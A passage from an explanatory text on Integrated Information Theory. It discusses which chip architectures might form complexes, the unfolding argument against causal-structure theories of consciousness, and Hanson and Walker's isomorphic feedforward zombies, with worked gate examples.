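| Static memory | Each cell holds its bit in a small loop, and engineers try to keep neighbouring cells from affecting each other | At most many tiny complexes, as in the map |
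| Systolic array, a grid of multipliers in some AI chips | Data pass across the grid in fixed directions | No complex for the array as a whole, because cutting the reverse direction costs nothing |
| Array whose neighbouring cells affect each other both ways | Each cell helps to determine the next states of its neighbours | Possibly an extended structure, if the array has a higher φₛ than its parts |

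These are expectations from the general design, since nobody has unfolded the cause-effect structure of such a chip. Systolic arrays are the clearest example of how layout can mislead. They have connections between neighbours, which the map lacks, but influence never returns to where it started. An outside circuit could send the results back to the start, but if it did so through a shared memory, that memory would be another bottleneck.

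Engineers have also built image-processing chips called cellular neural networks, in which neighbouring cells do influence each other in both directions. If IIT applies to any existing hardware as it does to a cortical grid, these chips are natural candidates. Their cells' influence on each other would need to outweigh each cell's influence on itself, as the dot-following grid shows. The cells would also need some variability to satisfy the 2025 revision, but not so much that the array breaks into small patches. All this depends on identifying the right grain, which remains an open problem for real hardware.

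An array that met these conditions might have a spatial experience even if it had nothing to do with vision and its cells were storing prices or predicting the weather. The felt space would come from the cells' effects on each other, and the numbers they represented would matter only through the cells' states.

### The unfolding argument

IIT lets two systems behave identically while only one has any experience. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, consider this fatal to IIT and to other theories that tie consciousness to a particular causal structure, such as recurrent processing theory, which requires feedback in the brain. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

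1. Scientists test theories of consciousness by relying on what people say and do.
2. For any network with loops, it is possible to build a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. Every experiment would therefore produce the same reports with the feedforward network as with the original.
4. IIT says that the original is conscious and the feedforward network is not. If the reports are reliable evidence, IIT is wrong about one of them. If they are not, no experiment of this kind can test IIT.

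The three-unit loop shows why the second step works and how many units it requires. The unrolled chain matches the loop exactly, but only for as many steps as it has layers. At 30 milliseconds per step, an hour of activity takes 120,000 steps and about 360,000 units, compared with three in the loop. An unrolled brain would be far too large to build, so nobody will ever have to decide in practice whether to believe its reports. The argument still stands, because it only requires that such a system be possible.

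Marshall and colleagues describe how IIT's proponents would defend its claims about such systems. The proponents begin with healthy adult humans, who certainly have experiences, and test whether changes in the brain alter experience as the theory predicts. If the theory does well there, they apply it to cases where reports are unavailable or misleading. Scientists in other fields also trust well-tested theories about things nobody can observe directly.

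However, the argument also applies to the tests on humans. As in the planned experiment on silent cells in mice, behaviour cannot reveal a change in causal structure that leaves all outputs the same. IIT's claims about unrolled networks therefore depend largely on how well its structures explain experience, above all why space feels extended.

The same problem arises between systems that all have loops. Albantakis and colleagues describe three small circuits that could control an electronic tollbooth. Each counts eight valid coins, opens the gate and starts again. The circuits perform the same function and go through the same pattern of overall states, but have different Φ-structures. If they were complex enough to describe their experiences, they could give the same description of experiences that differ in quality.

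The unfolding argument may also prove too much. A gigantic table could list the right output for every possible series of inputs up to some length. It would produce the same reports as a person without broadcasting information between parts or forming higher-level representations of its own states. Theories that require those processes would face a similar objection. A defender of such a theory could answer that a table's reports are not trustworthy, but an IIT proponent can give the same answer about a feedforward network. Only a theory based solely on inputs and outputs is completely safe from the argument.

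### Feedforward systems of the same size

An unrolled network is so much larger than the original that one might attribute its lack of experience to the difference in size. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, removed this difference by constructing philosophical zombies (systems that behave exactly like conscious ones but have no experience) with the same number of units and states as the originals.

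In their simplest example, the original consists of an AND gate, which comes on only if both gates were on, and an OR gate, which comes on if at least one was. In the zombie, the first gate copies itself and the second is an OR gate with input from both. The second gate never affects the first. With 0 for off and 1 for on, and the first gate listed first, the two systems match as follows:

| State of the original | Next state | Matching state of the zombie | Next state |
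|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |

The match is an isomorphism between the two systems' patterns of states. Each has three states that stay as they are and one that leads into another. Hanson and Walker calculated that the original had a positive Φ under IIT 3.0 and the zombie a Φ of zero. They did the same with a three-gate system, and asked what the original, while cycling through its states, could experience that the zombie does not. In their view, the systems differ mathematically only in the labels for their states, and any measure of consciousness should give isomorphic systems the same value.

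Hanson and Walker found that a system has such a twin only if its pattern of states is highly symmetrical, and that sufficiently complex patterns need feedback if the number of units stays the same. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem guarantees that every finite system has a version with one-way connections between components, but that version may be larger.

Their zombies are also not strictly feedforward, because some gates affect themselves. Under IIT 4.0, a gate that reliably copies itself is a complex with a φₛ of 1 ibit, so the two-gate zombie would have at least one tiny experience. The original pair of gates, however, never forms a complex under IIT 4.0. When its AND gate is off, that gate stays off whatever the OR gate does, so cutting the connection from the OR gate makes no difference. When both gates are on, cutting the connection to the OR gate makes no difference. The remaining state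 never follows from any other, so it has no cause. This example therefore no longer contrasts an integrated system with a zombie. The three-gate example is harder to dismiss, because its XOR and XNOR gates respond to every change in a single input.

Noise also makes exact twins harder to find. If each gate in the original occasionally goes wrong, independently of the other, an error in the OR gate can turn 00 into 01. In the zombie, the matching change is from 00 to 11, which requires both gates to go wrong together. The zombie's errors would therefore not be independent, which conflicts with IIT's assumption that units do not influence each other within a single step. Since the 2025 revision requires some variability, proponents could reject these particular twins on this ground, but not the unrolled chain, which reproduces the loop's noise exactly.

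Their main reply is that the systems differ in more than labels. The gates are physical, and an experimenter who switches the second gate affects the first in one system but not in the other. Hanson and Walker acknowledge that someone can tie consciousness to the physical implementation in this way, but they don't see how to test whether the difference is felt.

They also raise a problem for the appeal to evolution. If two circuits of the same size do the same thing equally efficiently, natural selection does not favour the one with more integrated information. Evolution could still favour integration in tasks that need feedback when resources are limited, and much of what brains do may be of this kind. For other tasks, the agreement between what people experience and what they do would need another explanation.

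Hanson and Walker's requirement that isomorphic systems have the same experience would make the quality of experience harder to explain. The pattern of overall states specifies which state follows which, but does not divide a state into units. IIT explains space entirely through overlaps between subsets of units, so without units that explanation is unavailable. A theory that met the requirement would have to explain the extendedness of space in terms of the order of a system's states.
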